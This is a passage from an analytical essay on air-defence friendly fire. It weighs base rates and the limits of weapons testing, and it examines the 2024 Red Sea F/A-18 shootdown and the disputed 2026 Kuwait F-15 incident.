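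The reports on the Vincennes were very unreliable, but in Iraq the starting odds were the larger problem. There were 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, so before any other evidence the odds were about 4,600 to one that a flying object was friendly. Evidence would have to be about 4,600 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft to make the odds even, and 41,000 times as likely to reach Johnson's 90-10 in favor of a missile. A single report that is wrong one time in a thousand can be at most about a thousand times as likely for a missile. A crew would therefore need several pieces of evidence that could not all be wrong for the same reason, and two Patriot radars running the same software did not provide that.

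These are averages over a whole month, and a real crew would adjust them for where it was and what it had heard. But it can do so only if it knows roughly how often the system identifies a friend as an enemy. A trial in which every contact is a target drone can measure how often Aegis or Patriot hits an attacker, but not how often it would recognise an airliner.

### The Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

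In December 2024 the Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), the ship mistook the aircraft for a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships there.

As described, the incident resembles the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, but the two may have had different causes. The Aegis computer might have mislabelled the aircraft, or the crew might have misjudged a track that the computer displayed correctly, as on the Vincennes. The mistaken identification alone does not show that the Navy knew of the particular fault before that night, as the institutional explanation requires, or that no trial could have revealed it, as the testing warning requires.

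The case from Kuwait is weaker still, because the weapon is in dispute. On 1 March 2026 friendly fire brought down three US F-15s, killing no one. New Lines Magazine wrote that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot operated by Kuwait, but did not say whose consensus. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. When the magazine published its article on 5 March, the United States and Kuwait had both acknowledged friendly fire, and an investigation was pending.

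If a Kuwaiti pilot shot the F-15s down, Patriot's automation played no part, and the incident doesn't belong in an argument about Patriot crews and their screens. Despite its headline, the article contains no evidence that artificial intelligence was involved. It does raise a good question about whether the IFF of all three aircraft could have failed. Three separate failures at once would be a remarkable coincidence, so a shared cause is more likely, such as wrong codes, a fault in the equipment that sent the IFF query, or a shooter who never sent one. Any of these could have happened whether a Patriot crew or a Kuwaiti pilot fired.

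Defense Opinion's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* calls the friendly fire a structural failure, the predictable result of allies fighting one battle with several unconnected air pictures. If investigators confirmed this, it would strongly support the institutional explanation, because the Defense Science Board described the same lack of connection in 2005. Until the weapon and the cause are settled, though, it is an interpretation that fits what people already believed about air defence.

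### The cases that nobody investigates

The Vincennes, the Tornado and the two F/A-18s are well known because something went wrong. There is usually no board of inquiry when a crew correctly identifies an airliner and lets it pass, so it is easy to mistake a common feature of military life for the cause of an accident.

The GAO audit provides a partial check because GAO chose its cases by rule and before the Vincennes shootdown. It picked six weapons from ten eligible ones because they were recent and had similar missions. All six trials had significant problems with how realistically they stressed the equipment, and five had problems with how they stressed the people. Unrealistic testing was therefore normal for major weapons of the time. It may have made the Vincennes accident more likely, but it alone cannot explain why this ship shot down an airliner when other Aegis cruisers did not.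 GAO also warned against extending its results to nuclear systems or to weapons at an earlier stage, so the audit is not direct evidence about SDI.

The institutional explanation has a similar weakness. Anyone who looks back from an accident will nearly always find an unheeded warning, because complicated weapons have lists of faults awaiting repair. In 2013 DOT&E had seven earlier recommendations for Patriot still open and added two more. If a Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft the following year, at least one of the nine would probably have looked like a warning of it. A fair test would use lists compiled before any accident, for many weapons, and compare what happened after the services repaired a fault with what happened after they left it.

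The record of successes is selective too. The Army can count the missiles that Patriot hit, but it is much harder to establish how many friendly aircraft its crews correctly left alone. Alpha Battery held its fire on the night White died, and Echo Battery did so the next day. These are two of the best examples of such restraint, and they are public largely because a television reporter had been travelling with the battalion.
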